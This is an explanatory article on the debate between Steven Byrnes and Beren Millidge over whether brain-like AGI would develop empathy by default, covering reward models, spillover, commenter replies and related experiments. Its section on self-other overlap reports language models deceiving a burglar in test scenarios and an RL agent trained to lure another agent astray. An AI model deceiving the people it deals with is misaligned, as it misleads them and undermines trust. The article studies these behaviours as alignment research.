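# Byrnes's "Against empathy-by-default" and whether brain-like AGI would learn to care about others

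## Why might empathy arise without being built in?

*Against empathy-by-default* is an essay that Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, published on the web forum LessWrong on 16 October 2024. Byrnes argues that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learns the way a brain learns would not come to care about people unless someone designed it to. An AGI is an AI that can do the whole range of things human intelligence can do. He is responding mainly to Beren Millidge, a neuroscience and AI researcher who argued in 2023 that empathy is a side effect of how mammalian brains estimate reward. If Millidge is right, an AGI built along similar lines might develop some empathy too.

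### How a brain-like AGI would work

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical AI that learns and plans by algorithms similar to the human brain's. Byrnes thinks those algorithms are a form of model-based reinforcement learning, in which the system builds a model of its surroundings, imagines the results of various actions, and picks the ones it expects to bring reward. He expects AI research to end up at brain-like AGI, and thinks large language models will not scale to true general intelligence. Many AI researchers disagree. Even according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk that is sympathetic to Byrnes, his model of the brain has little to offer AI safety if those researchers are right.

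Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum and makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, part of his introductory series on brain-like AGI, compares it to a neural network with random initial weights because its outputs are useless at birth and improve with experience. Genes still supply its learning rules and large-scale wiring. The Steering Subsystem is the rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify its circuits, which work from birth, and some of these circuits produce the rewards and punishments that train the Learning Subsystem.

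Take a hungry child who eats a piece of chocolate for the first time. Taste signals reach the brainstem, and a circuit there responds with a reward. Byrnes calls such a circuit an innate drive. It responds to sugar and fat on the tongue and has no access to the concept "chocolate", which belongs to the child's world model, the learned system of concepts with which she understands and predicts her surroundings. A week later she sees a wrapped bar on a shelf and wants it. Nothing has touched her tongue, so the wanting must come from somewhere other than the taste circuit. It comes from a learnt reward model, a function that estimates from experience how rewarding a situation or thought will be. (That is Millidge's term. Byrnes usually calls the output of this function the "valence guess", and treats the two as more or less equivalent.)

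Whoever builds a brain-like AGI has to choose its innate drives. In *Two subsystems*, the next post in the series, Byrnes argues that some drives, such as curiosity, are probably necessary for general intelligence, but the social instincts behind sympathy, guilt and loyalty are not. His evidence is partly personal: he has known a couple of high-functioning sociopaths who understood science and people well and carried out elaborate plans. This evidence is anecdotal, but one genuine case would be enough to show that general intelligence doesn't require those instincts. Developers in a hurry could then leave them out and still get a capable machine, and at present nobody knows how to put them in. It therefore matters whether care for others can arise without a drive designed to produce it.

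### Understanding a feeling and caring about it

Byrnes uses "empathy" to mean being moved by another's welfare in a prosocial way. Someone who is very good at imagining a victim's state of mind might use that skill to capture and torture him, and hardly anyone would call that person empathetic. Byrnes uses "empathetic simulation" to mean modelling what another person feels, with any motive or none. A child who watches her brother eat chocolate can model his pleasure accurately and be glad for him, envious, or bored.

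Byrnes accepts that this second capacity arises by default. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, a later post in his series, uses a punch in the stomach to explain why. Over a lifetime, the brain learns which activity in the world model goes with being punched, and so when to cringe. Watching a stranger get punched produces different but partly overlapping activity, so a weaker cringe signal travels quickly and involuntarily down to the Steering Subsystem. The observer may then feel concern, or satisfaction if the person punched is a rival. On Byrnes's account, innate circuitry determines which.

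Millidge makes much the same distinction. Neuroscientists commonly divide empathy into mentalizing (working out what someone thinks and feels), neural resonance (viscerally sharing another's pain) and prosocial motivation (wanting to help, even when helping requires sacrifice). Millidge expects mentalizing to emerge in any sufficiently powerful predictive system, because other agents are a real feature of the world and modelling their minds greatly improves prediction. He also thinks mentalizing has no motivational force by itself. For example, AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes a fixed utility function, could simulate a person's mind in full and feel nothing when it caused that person distress. Millidge and Byrnes therefore disagree about motivation.

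### Millidge's argument

Millidge made his case in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, which the AI company Conjecture also published on its website on 4 February 2023. He calls it "pretty speculative". He thinks the basic capacity for empathy arose as a by-product of the mammalian brain, and that evolution then elaborated it in some places and, in many cases, suppressed it. He disputes the common assumption that empathy is a special faculty that evolved because animals that help others get help in return and join stronger coalitions.

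The argument starts from the fact that the world model can be in an astronomical number of states, since every combination of people, objects and events is a different one, while the innate reward signal is very simple, perhaps a single number. No animal lives long enough to experience the reward of every state, yet it needs reward estimates for states it has never met, especially when it plans by comparing imagined futures. The brain must therefore use the states it has experienced to learn a function that estimates reward, and extend that function to the rest. Millidge treats this as ordinary supervised learning, in which the inputs are states of the cortex and the targets are the rewards that followed.

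Millidge had already made the parallel case for machines in *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022). The alternative to a learned estimate is a function, fixed in advance, that gives the right value for any state of the world. Such a function is hard to write even for an AI whose only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. If the function takes the AI's current sensory input, paperclips out of sight count for nothing, so the AI does best by staring at the ones it has instead of making more. If the function takes the AI's internal picture of the world, the programmers need to know beforehand how a future superintelligence will represent paperclips, and the function breaks whenever the AI revises its concepts. Chess and Go are easier because the rules define winning, but even there a program has to judge unfinished positions, and AlphaGo did so with a learned estimate. Millidge says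 he cannot prove that a fixed function is impossible for complex goals. The thought experiment is still a strong reason to expect that a capable planner will learn its values from examples, which is enough for the argument about empathy.

Empathy might also arise from the way a good world model stores knowledge. Chocolate melts and tastes sweet no matter who eats it, so an efficient learner will represent "eating chocolate" once and use the same concept for itself and for others. Millidge compares this to vision, where a system that recognizes a cup on the left of a scene also recognizes it on the right. He thinks it explains why mirror neurons fire both when an animal acts and when it watches another do the same thing, since they encode the action but not who performs it. A completely self-centred world model would need two copies of every concept, one for "me" and one for "others", which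 Millidge says would take at least twice the storage and twice the data.

The last step joins the two. If "I eat chocolate" and "my brother eats chocolate" share most of their representation, a reward model trained on the first will tend to give value to the second. In symbols, let *z* stand for a state of the world model and *r*(*z*) for the reward that the learnt model predicts there. One way to make "generalizes smoothly" precise is to say that *r* changes by at most some factor *L* per unit of distance between states:

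|*r*(*z*_other) − *r*(*z*_self)| ≤ *L* · ‖*z*_other − *z*_self‖

When the two states are close together and *L* is modest, the girl's estimate for her brother's chocolate cannot fall far below the estimate for her own. Likewise, her estimate for his pain cannot rise far above the estimate for her own. Her innate drives are wholly selfish, since her brother's chocolate never triggers her taste circuit, yet she ends up valuing his pleasure. Millidge calls this "proto-empathy" and describes it as a misgeneralization, an error relative to the rewards she actually receives. A handier name, taken from Byrnes's wording, is "spillover."

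The inequality also makes the argument's weak points easy to find. A world model can share a concept between two people and still track who is eating, because one extra marker for "me" or "him" takes far less storage than a second copy of everything. The storage argument therefore rules out total separation but doesn't establish how close the two states are. *L* is also learned. Enough experience of other people's chocolate could make the estimate drop steeply at the boundary between "me" and "him", which is the core of Byrnes's objection.

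Millidge attributes prosocial motivation to a reward model in the basal ganglia and the ventral tegmental area, a midbrain region central to reward. He attributes neural resonance to a separate predictor, mainly in the amygdala, that learns when to flinch or brace for pain. This predictor makes the same kind of mistake as the reward model when it detects pain-like features in the representation of someone else's injury and prepares the observer's body for a blow.

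Much of this has a precedent in psychology. According to the perception-action model of empathy and the closely related simulation theory, people understand another's state by mapping it onto their own representation of that state. Millidge acknowledges that his theory is very similar, but he also claims that no special ability had to evolve for this mapping, because any system that learns a reward model on top of a general world model will acquire it. Byrnes reads Marc Carauleanu, who has also written on AI alignment, as making similar claims based on the perception-action model.

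### What the theory predicts

If empathy depends on closeness in the world model, it should come in degrees and grow with similarity. Millidge finds both in people, who empathize more with members of their own group and with animals more closely related to us. Empathy should also appear wherever the architecture does, which means in essentially all mammals and in birds. He reports that rats become more sensitive to pain after seeing another rat shocked and will refuse to pull a food lever if it shocks a neighbour. Elephants and dolphins nurse injured companions, and apes console the losers of fights.

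These observations fit the theory but do little to distinguish it from the alternatives. An innate empathy circuit inherited from an early mammal would also be widespread among mammals, and there are familiar evolutionary reasons for animals to favour kin and allies over strangers. In a footnote, Millidge makes the more distinctive prediction that artificial agents with general world models will develop mirror neurons if they train among other agents. Even if that proved true, it would confirm only the shared concepts, which Byrnes already accepts.

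People can also switch empathy off, which looks like a problem for a theory that makes it automatic. Millidge answers with a brain-imaging study of Jewish Israeli and Palestinian Arab adolescents. Both groups at first showed empathy toward both sides, and only afterwards damped their response to the other side. Genes cannot specify who the enemy will be, so the damping must be learned, and Millidge infers that the cortex can edit the reward model's estimates according to context. The order of events fits his theory, but it fits Byrnes's about as well, because he describes empathetic simulation as a fast, involuntary response that later processing directs toward kindness or hostility.

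Psychopathy is a harder case because it looks like a missing module in an otherwise normal mind. Millidge argues instead that psychopaths have poor reward models across the board and that weak empathy is one symptom among several. He points out that they also tend to have blunted emotions, poor self-control, a pathological taste for risk, an abnormal amygdala and trouble learning from punishment. If he is right, people who learn normally from their own rewards and punishments should not lack empathy altogether, which can be tested. The two high-functioning sociopaths Byrnes knows look like counterexamples if he describes them accurately, but two people are too few to settle the question.

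### The hope for AGI, and its limits

The theory implies that an AGI may come to care to some degree about human experience, even when its rewards are purely selfish, if it learns its reward function and its representations of human states lie close to those of its own. Millidge sees reasons for optimism in the training, because such a system will learn from human writing, in environments that humans made, with goals that matter to humans. He adds that larger models might form better abstractions, which would widen their empathy, but might also draw finer distinctions, which would narrow it. The theory therefore gives no firm prediction about how scale affects empathy.

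He also suggests ways developers could encourage empathy. They could choose the reward model's architecture and training data so that it generalizes to people, or edit the world model to bring human states within its range. They could also test the system during training to measure how much empathy it has, and toward whom.

Millidge himself names embodiment as the obstacle. An AGI may run across a data centre and copy itself, while a human has one body and one brain that can't be copied. A commenter on the post took this further, asking what happens when humans and AIs lack a "common currency" of experience. A machine that has never been hungry or tasted anything gets no reward from eating chocolate, so it has no reward to carry over to a child eating it. Millidge agreed that much depends on how the AGI comes to conceive of itself, and on whether that conception is at all close to its concept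 of a human.

He also doesn't expect spillover alone to make an AGI safe. He notes that human history is largely a history of war, even though humans have empathy. The planner adds another problem, which he had described in 2022. A system that searches hard for highly rated plans will tend to find plans that its reward model mistakenly overrates. In the comments, he accepted that almost any proxy of this kind fails under strong enough optimization. He claims there only that spillover might give developers a first signal of concern for others, which deliberate training would then have to strengthen and make robust.

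## Would learning erase empathy that arises by accident?

Byrnes agrees that a reward model may at first assign value to other people's pleasures, but he denies that this lasts. The girl gets no reward when her brother eats chocolate, so the learning process that built her estimate will also correct it.

### Tofu and feta

*Against empathy-by-default* makes the case with tofu and feta, which look alike and can both be picked up with a fork, but differ in taste, ingredients and nutrition. Adults who know both foods have a separate opinion of each, even though by Millidge's reasoning the two should lie close together in the world model and a liking for tofu should carry over to feta.

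Byrnes then compares "me eating tofu" with "my friend Ahmed eating tofu". Somebody eats tofu in both cases, but Byrnes chews it, tastes it and feels full afterwards only in the first. Adults of sound mind don't confuse the two. So, he says, our feelings about our own meal should have no direct effect on our feelings about Ahmed's unless evolution has added a special mechanism. He applies the same argument to comfort and happiness.

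The argument needs four premises:

1. The world model tells the two cases apart.
2. The innate rewards differ between them.
3. The reward model can represent that difference.
4. Learning continues for long enough to correct the error.

The first is hard to deny, because a world model that merged the two cases would make bad predictions about who is still hungry. The second holds only for a creature whose innate drives are selfish. Byrnes thinks most humans also have social drives, so his argument is about what would happen without them. For the third, he says that the reward model learns "edges", places where similar situations bring different rewards. The example of the foods shows that human brains can do this at least some of the time.

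Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the kind of system. A brain keeps learning throughout life, and so would the AGI that Byrnes has in mind. A system that its developers train once and then freeze may not meet the premise. If its training contained few cases in which someone else got the chocolate, it would keep whatever spillover it had when training stopped, whereas many such cases would already have removed the spillover.

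### A worked example

A toy calculation, which comes from neither Byrnes nor Millidge, shows how the correction works. Suppose the reward model has only two features to go on, "chocolate is eaten" and "it is me". Each has a weight that starts at 0, and the predicted reward is the sum of the weights of the features present. The real reward is 1 when the girl eats and 0 when her brother does. After each event, the weight of every feature present changes by half the error:

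new weight = old weight + ½ × (real reward − predicted reward)

The girl eats first. The prediction was 0 and the reward is 1, so both weights rise to 0.5. She now values her own chocolate at 1 and, through spillover, her brother's at 0.5, though his has never brought her any reward.

Then her brother eats. She predicted 0.5 and got 0, so the weight of "chocolate is eaten" falls to 0.25. When she next eats, she predicts 0.75, which is too low, and both weights rise by 0.125. She now predicts 1 for her own chocolate again, but only 0.375 for her brother's. Each further pair of events cuts the remaining spillover by a quarter.

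| Pairs of events after the first | Value of her own chocolate | Value of her brother's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.03 |

Learning gradually shifts credit for the reward to the feature "it is me". In the previous section's inequality, the distance between the two states stays the same while *L*, the steepness of the estimate between them, grows.

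Three changes to the model could preserve the spillover. If the girl learns nothing when her brother eats, the spillover stays at 0.5 permanently, so an evolved mechanism could protect empathy by blocking the error signal on those occasions. Such a mechanism could also supply a real reward of 0.5 whenever he eats, which would make the prediction correct. Removing the feature "it is me" would work too, since the model would then have to value both cases equally, but the girl could no longer prefer her own chocolate.

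The speed of the decline depends on the chosen learning rate. Byrnes writes that the motivational effect of spillover "doesn't even last five minutes", but his argument establishes only that the effect declines, not how quickly. In a real brain, the duration would depend on how fast the brain learns and how often it encounters cases that correct the spillover.

### What Byrnes concedes

Byrnes accepts that spillover occurs. A child who loves tofu may like the look of feta until they taste it or someone explains that it is a different food. Similarly, a baby who likes hugs may lump together "I get hugged" and "someone else gets hugged", and enjoy both. He thinks this plausibly happens for at least one moment in very early childhood, but he doesn't think it matters much.

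Byrnes also accepts that the overlap in concepts is permanent. Thinking about Ahmed's tofu and thinking about one's own probably activate some of the same neurons in the temporal lobe, the ones that encode what tofu is. This overlap causes no errors, so there is no reason for learning to remove it. Byrnes suspects that the evolved mechanisms behind human social instincts use the overlap, and he denies only that it produces care without such a mechanism.

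### Simulation, mirror neurons and wincing

The AI alignment researcher Jan Kulveit replied that he had expected a different argument for empathy. In that argument, other people are the most important part of our surroundings and very hard to predict, but each of us has a brain, which is excellent hardware for simulating a human. Using it to simulate another person's thinking is efficient, and it activates some of the same bodily and goal-related machinery, so we end up with similar feelings.

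Byrnes answered that he disputes only the step from simulation to prosocial motivation. Another commenter illustrated the difference with a player who turns a losing game around at the last minute. The player can model the opponent's dismay perfectly well, and responds with glee. The glee is a reaction to the simulated dismay, not a copy of it, so a more accurate simulation wouldn't make the player kinder.

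*Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?* tries to close this gap with a version of the simulation argument in which humans model themselves using circuits that first evolved to model other apes. A prediction that a companion will be happy therefore goes to the same "memory address" as a prediction of one's own happiness. Another circuit reads that address and produces the feeling, unless a flag marks the prediction as someone else's. The proposal is openly speculative, and Byrnes's objection still applies. If the reading circuit learns from its mistakes, it should learn to use the flag every time. If it can't learn, it is innate wiring, which is what Byrnes says empathy needs. The essay adds that evolution had reason to keep the arrangement because it helps people cooperate. It also finds no obvious reason why an idealized learner, built as a market of traders who bet on predictions, would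 develop empathy by default.

Kulveit's second suggestion was that humans have a powerful system for learning by imitation, which leads to empathy by mirroring other people's brain activity. Byrnes regards many claims about mirror neurons as "pretty sketchy". Even if Kulveit's suggestion is right, evolution built this dedicated imitation system, so it wouldn't show that a general learning algorithm produces empathy by default. A neuron could also fire for both the observer's own actions and another person's without the observer wanting that person to succeed.

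Wincing is harder to explain, because adults still cringe when a stranger gets punched, even though a lifetime of such sights has never hurt them. Byrnes replies that false alarms do little harm. If a flash in the corner of your eye has a 2% chance of preceding a blow, it is worth cringing every time, because about 50 needless cringes do far less harm than one serious injury. The brain should therefore learn only weakly from false alarms. Few people see punches at close range often enough for such weak learning to stop the cringing, and Byrnes says he has become fairly desensitized to punches on television.

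He adds that judging whether a thought is good or bad is much more refined than judging when to cringe, and guesses that the brain uses something like 10,000 times as many neurons for the first. That judgment must handle thoughts such as "I'll do X in order to avoid Y", where a worse Y makes the thought more attractive. A system that can do that should easily separate "I get punched" from "he gets punched".

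This defence is reasonable, but it concedes part of the argument. If the brain barely corrects false alarms in Millidge's separate predictor for flinching, some neural resonance could last into adulthood with no mechanism to protect it. Desensitization is also weaker evidence for unlearning than it looks. In the comments on *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Byrnes himself suggested that people who see many punches may stop cringing mostly because they learn to direct their attention elsewhere.

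### Do feelings carry over by analogy?

A related objection concerns reasoning by analogy. If I work out how Ahmed feels by imagining myself in his unpleasant situation, imagining it is unpleasant for me. Byrnes at first replied that, by the same logic, using one's experience of tofu to work out how to pick up feta would make feta seem tasty. A commenter pointed out that this isn't quite parallel, because if picking up tofu with a fork feels good, it is sensible to expect that picking up feta will feel good too.

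Byrnes agreed, but said that it depends on why someone likes picking up tofu. Some people might enjoy the feeling of the fork sliding into it, and that pleasure does carry over to feta. Others pick up tofu only because they are hungry and like how it tastes, which gives them no reason to pick up a food they dislike. He concluded that the brain tracks why something is good or bad, and carries the feeling over to a new situation only when the same reason applies there. Being punched is bad because it hurts. A sociopath who sees Ahmed punched may briefly think of being punched himself, but he dismisses the thought because he feels no pain when Ahmed is hurt.

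Byrnes also argues that a moment's discomfort from a stray thought seems far too weak to explain why people endure torture and overturn their lives out of empathy. Another commenter noted that people can avoid the discomfort by not thinking about the other person's feelings, with almost no downside if that person has no power over them. Even if the discomfort lasted, it would therefore give a selfish agent a reason to look away, but not necessarily a reason to help.

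Most of the evidence on both sides is introspection about everyday cases. It shows that human brains can separate similar situations, but it can't show that they always do so when the only difference is who is having the experience.

### How much Millidge concedes

Byrnes had already raised this problem in the comments on Millidge's post in 2023. He used the chocolate example to argue that error signals would train away the response to others. Yet human adults have empathy, so something must keep it from disappearing.

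Byrnes considered three explanations. The reward model might have no information about whose experience it is, but he thought this would be hard to build. Some form of regularization, which keeps a learned model simple, might preserve the overlap, though he didn't know how. He preferred the third, in which the brain detects that a thought is an empathetic simulation and then withholds the error signal or does something else with the information.

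Millidge replied that the unlearning probably "happens a lot", and that people lose much of their empathy with age and experience. He suggested that where empathy survives, the brain picks up the spillover signal and turns it into real reward. Another brain region might check whether the signal concerns a friend or an enemy. Pleasure at a friend's happiness would then earn a positive reward, producing shared joy, while pleasure at an enemy's happiness would earn a negative one, producing schadenfreude. In the toy example, this mechanism would supply a real reward when the brother eats.

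Byrnes asked how that region could tell friend from enemy, and how exactly the signal would produce the full range of social emotions. In 2024 he still found Millidge's answer "a bit vague".

Byrnes and Millidge disagree much less than the titles of their posts suggest. Both think that raw spillover tends to fade and that lasting empathy needs an extra mechanism that changes what the brain learns from it. They differ on how quickly the spillover fades and how much the mechanism has to do. Millidge allows that the mechanism could be partly learned, while Byrnes looks for it in innate circuitry.

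The concession matters most for AI. A commenter predicted that human empathy depends on an evolved nudge, which an AI would lack. Millidge largely agreed, and said that whether an AI develops social behaviours, and which ones, will depend on its reward function and training data. So developers can build on his theory, but it is no longer a reason to expect lasting care from an AI with purely selfish rewards.

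### Tests in artificial networks

Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tried to create overlap on purpose. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, they fine-tuned three language models to make them process statements about themselves and about others more similarly. One prompt in each pair gave the model the goal of stealing an item and asked which room it would suggest to itself. The other replaced the model with a burglar called Bob. The training reduced the average squared difference between the model's activations on the two prompts at a single layer.

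The main test gives the model a scenario in which it wants to steal an expensive object. Bob wants the object too and asks which room it is in. Sending him to the room with the cheap object counts as deception. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning five times for each model and tested each resulting version on 250 variations of the scenario.

| Model | Deceptive answers before | With a request to be honest | After fine-tuning |
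|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

The effect often carried over to new situations. In a treasure hunt that the fine-tuning had not covered, deception fell from about 100% to zero in the two larger models but hardly changed in Mistral. Scores on a standard set of conversation tasks, used to measure general ability, stayed about the same for Mistral and fell slightly for the other two. The models could still distinguish themselves from Bob. When asked where Bob believed an object to be, Mistral and Gemma answered correctly every time and CalmeRys 95% of the time. This matters because a model that confused itself with its user might respond to a request for a sandwich by making one for itself.

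These are large changes in behaviour, but they aren't evidence of unrewarded care. The researchers added a training objective to produce the overlap, so it didn't arise by default. The fine-tuning also rewarded the model for treating a suggestion to Bob like a suggestion to itself, which is close to training it to give the answer that the test counts as honest. And the test checks whether the model tells a burglar where the valuables are, which is a poor measure of concern for anyone's welfare.

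Carauleanu and colleagues also ran a reinforcement learning experiment, which is closer to Byrnes's question. Only the blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal, so the red agent follows it. The researchers rewarded one version of the blue agent for luring the red agent to the wrong landmark, and gave another version no reason to deceive. The honest version had more self-other overlap, and with more than 500 episodes, the researchers could identify the deceiver every time from the overlap score. They then trained the deceptive version for another 10,000 episodes with an added overlap objective. It then behaved much like the honest one, even though it could still earn rewards for deceiving.

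The overlap objective stayed in place throughout the experiment, so we can't tell whether the overlap would last without it when the reward works against it. "Self" and "other" also have unusual meanings here. The "self" case is a scene with the red agent out of view, and the "other" case is the same scene with the red agent in view. Training the network to process the two alike teaches it to disregard the red agent. A blue agent that disregards the red agent following it will go straight to the goal, which looks honest but involves no concern for the red agent.

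In a University of Bath master's dissertation, *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, Wyrick (2025) looked for overlap that nobody had directly trained. The dissertation uses a game in which two characters, Frog and Toad, lose energy as they move across rough ground. If either runs out of energy, it gets stuck and neither can advance. Frog can give up one unit of energy to help Toad. Wyrick generated about six million game states, labelled each with the best move for Frog, and trained small networks in 50 configurations to predict the label.

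In a network with two hidden layers of 17 neurons, four neurons in the first layer responded to either character's distress. One had an average activity of 0.003 when neither character was in distress and about 0.04 or higher when either was. This supports Millidge's prediction that networks will develop something like mirror neurons when they have to deal with other agents, at least in a game where the two characters depend on each other.

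It provides much less evidence about motivation. The network learned to help because Wyrick had labelled "help" as the correct move in some states. The shared neurons mostly fed a unit that made Frog leap ahead to save itself. One route to helping relied on neurons that responded mainly to Toad's distress, and another combined those with the shared ones. The shared signal could therefore contribute to either self-protection or helping.

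Wyrick also found that the mirror pattern peaked early, once the network had become basically competent, and then declined as its predictions improved. This resembles the decline that Byrnes expects for spillover. However, the index measures shared activity, not the value that a network assigns to Toad's welfare, and Byrnes expects some shared activity to last.

The most direct test is Yoshida and Man's *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025). They used reinforcement learning to train agents to keep their own internal state healthy, much as an animal regulates its energy. In one setup, an agent could observe its partner's internal state. In another, the partner's state directly affected the agent's own, so a partner's distress made the agent worse off. Across three simple environments, prosocial behaviour arose only when the two states were directly linked.

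Byrnes would predict this result. Knowing about another's distress wasn't enough, and the designers had built in the link that did work. The finding doesn't rule out a brief spillover early in training, and agents in richer environments might behave differently. Yoshida and Man also showed that an agent can learn to infer its partner's condition from outward signs of emotion, by working backwards from how it produces such signs itself. That method assumes that the two agents have somewhat similar bodies, but an AGI in a data centre would not have a body like a human's.

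## Can kindness be learned from ordinary rewards and upbringing?

In the chocolate example, spillover fades because the girl gains nothing when her brother eats. But a child who shares often gets thanks, playmates and a piece of the next bar, so a learner with entirely selfish innate drives could become kind through ordinary rewards and perhaps stay kind for life.

Byrnes discussed this possibility in the comments on *Against empathy-by-default*, where he separated three ways in which people might come to act kindly:

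- **(A) Self-interest.** Kindness leads to better food, less pain and so on. It stops when betrayal pays better.
- **(B) A social drive.** An innate drive makes kindness rewarding in itself, for example through pleasure at another person's happiness. It survives a change of circumstances.
- **(C) Overgeneralized self-interest.** Kindness begins because it pays, turns into a general habit, and persists where it no longer pays.

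Byrnes thinks the first two exist and that people rightly distrust the first, which they call flattery or sucking up. He doesn't believe the third exists. An optimist about AGI would most like the third to be real, because it would produce lasting kindness without anyone designing a social drive.

### Habits that people drop

Byrnes objects that overgeneralization would explain far too much. Throughout his childhood it was illegal, dangerous and taboo for him to drive, but he started without hesitation once he was old enough. He also gave up his old address, bedtime, hobbies and religious practices. If people kept every habit that was once useful, they would wear winter coats in the tropics. A small child likewise has selfish reasons to want healthy, happy parents, but most of those reasons disappear once the child becomes financially independent. Byrnes also doesn't see why niceness to parents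 would spread to everyone else, since children who call their parents "mom and dad" don't call strangers that.

Byrnes thinks some childhood habits last mainly because the adult compares them with the alternatives and prefers them, or because the alternatives never come to mind. For example, someone from a religious town may keep their faith without thinking about it until atheist friends in the city lead them to consider leaving it. But everyone has thought of not doing a nice thing, so kindness can't last just because the selfish option never comes to mind.

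The driving example is weaker than it looks. Adults tell children that they may not drive *yet*, so a teenager who drives after getting a licence is still following the rule. Few parents teach children to be kind only until a certain age. The example shows that people adapt when a clear condition changes, but it is less informative about a habit whose benefits are spread over thousands of small encounters.

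### What if kindness nearly always pays?

One commenter replied that kindness can last without becoming a fixed habit, because people keep correctly predicting that it will benefit them. The commenter argued that Byrnes started driving because his situation had changed, whereas niceness brings good responses in almost every environment. The commenter explained psychopathy in the same way, saying that in many cases antisocial behaviour develops in abusive homes where niceness brought no benefit, and that many psychopaths behave well in stable settings with strong social feedback.

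This reply works only if the learner can't recognize when unkindness would earn more, or if the extra reward is small enough for penalties to cancel. Suppose, for illustration, that kindness earns a reward of 1 in 95 encounters out of 100 and nothing in the other five, while unkindness always earns 0.5. A learner that can't recognize the five exceptions will value kindness at about 0.95 and be kind every time. A learner that can recognize them will be unkind in those five and earn 97.5 instead of 95. That gain is small, and a few legal penalties would remove it. But if one of the five is a chance to seize something worth 1,000, good behavior in the other 99 encounters won't stop the learner from taking it.

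Byrnes therefore denies that self-interest is enough for a safe AGI. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* raises a related worry that human virtues such as honesty and helpfulness may rely on a balance of power that would not exist between people and a superintelligence. The commenter didn't defend pure self-interest either, and expected innate mechanisms such as pleasure in smiles, a liking for touch and infant-care instincts to start the process.

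### Barnett and moral principles

Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, joined the thread after Byrnes associated him with the view that self-interest is sufficient. His actual position is closer to the overgeneralization view. He argues that a good legal and social order makes it selfishly worthwhile to help others. Where theft is illegal and money comes from jobs, people earn a living by being useful. Such an order is not guaranteed, and a society that never penalized shoplifters would suffer for it. But in prosperous, peaceful societies, even a psychopath usually has little to gain from hurting people.

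Barnett thinks most people learn not to hurt others as a moral principle ("it is wrong to hurt people") instead of a practical one ("hurting people doesn't help me"). The moral principle keeps them from betraying each other as soon as conditions change. He thinks morals follow incentives over longer periods. If slaughtering animals became illegal and taboo, he expects most people would eventually feel that hurting animals is wrong. He concludes that environment usually explains more about people's morality than genes do, and he distinguishes this view from empathy by default.

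Byrnes answered by pointing to habits that are usually useful but never become moral rules, such as using a bookmark, wearing shoes that fit and sleeping in the bed instead of on the floor beside it. Nobody thinks it is wicked to break these habits, and a reader whose book is too fragile for a bookmark doesn't use one. He thinks the moral cases differ because other people's opinions matter in them. Humans have an innate drive to take pride in following the norms of people they admire. He later explained this drive by what he calls Approval Reward.

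Barnett replied that he had never meant that all useful behaviour becomes moral. He offered as a good first guess that people moralize what others teach them to moralize. Adults teach children that punching is wrong but give no moral lesson about shredding a banknote. He admitted that this doesn't explain why adults choose some behaviours and not others. His deeper guess was that moral conviction makes commitments credible. You would sooner leave your belongings with someone who thinks theft is wrong than with someone who merely finds it unprofitable. If so, people would moralize conduct that affects trust, but not behaviour such as using bookmarks.

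Barnett's account deals well with the bookmarks, but it explains why conviction is useful without explaining how a brain comes to have it. A purely selfish learner would do best to look committed while remaining free to cheat, so something must stop it from revising the conviction when cheating would benefit it. If an innate drive to honour norms does this, Barnett's account becomes a version of Byrnes's. Appealing to teaching leaves the same gap, because a child who doesn't care what the teacher thinks will respond to a lesson about theft only out of fear of punishment.

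Barnett and Byrnes also disagree less about human motives than it first appears. Barnett uses "largely selfish" to mean that people care mostly about themselves, their families, friends and tribe. He accepts that concern for distant strangers is often sincere, but says that few people will give up much to help them. Byrnes replies that love of children and friends already involves innate drives, and points to mice, which have particular hormones and cell groups in the hypothalamus for parental care.

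He also accuses Barnett of conflating individual decisions with cultural evolution. An individual who wants to look good to respected people could adopt almost any norm, even hopping backwards on one foot. Across a society, drives such as hunger and friendship push norms toward eating well and treating friends decently, while other pressures sustain religious fasts and painful initiations. On this view, Barnett's incentives help explain which norms spread. People care about those norms because of the drive Byrnes describes, and an AGI without it would face only the incentives.

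### How much can parents teach?

In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes argues that reinforcement learning generally keeps adjusting people to whatever their innate rewards favour in their present surroundings, rather than leaving them stuck with patterns they learned as children. His evidence is that the effects of parenting style fade as children grow up and that whole populations change their views, as Americans did on gay marriage. He thinks new jobs, cities and romances make people try out other patterns of thought and discover which ones suit them. He allows for exceptions, including regional accents and some childhood phobias.

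Parents also have little control over a child's rewards. They may praise good behaviour a few times a day, sometimes for the wrong thing, and the child may not even enjoy the praise. But a child who enjoys defiant thoughts is rewarded immediately for each one, perhaps 3,000 times a day in Byrnes's illustration.

Byrnes supports this with evidence that adult personality depends much more on genes than on parenting, leaving aside abuse and neglect. That evidence can't settle his dispute with Barnett, because heritability measures what accounts for differences between people in a population. If everyone in a country learns that slavery is wrong, the lesson creates no differences for a twin study to detect, however much it changes behaviour. The shift in views on gay marriage even supports Barnett's claim that morals follow the environment, though it counts against the idea that they stay fixed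 once learned.

### Shard theory

*Shard Theory* (2022), a series of essays by the AI alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner and their colleagues, gives a fuller account of how learned values might outlive the rewards that formed them. Like Byrnes, Pope and Turner start from the assumption that the cortex learns from scratch, and Byrnes thinks the early discussions of shard theory drew heavily on his own post on that idea.

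Their main example is a baby who drinks some juice. The sugar triggers an innate reward, and the brain strengthens the computations that had just led to it, such as those that made the baby reach for a pouch within view. As the child's world model improves, the same process produces more complex behaviour, such as going to the kitchen. The result is a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in situations like those in which it formed. A person has many shards, each of which makes some plans more likely and others less likely.

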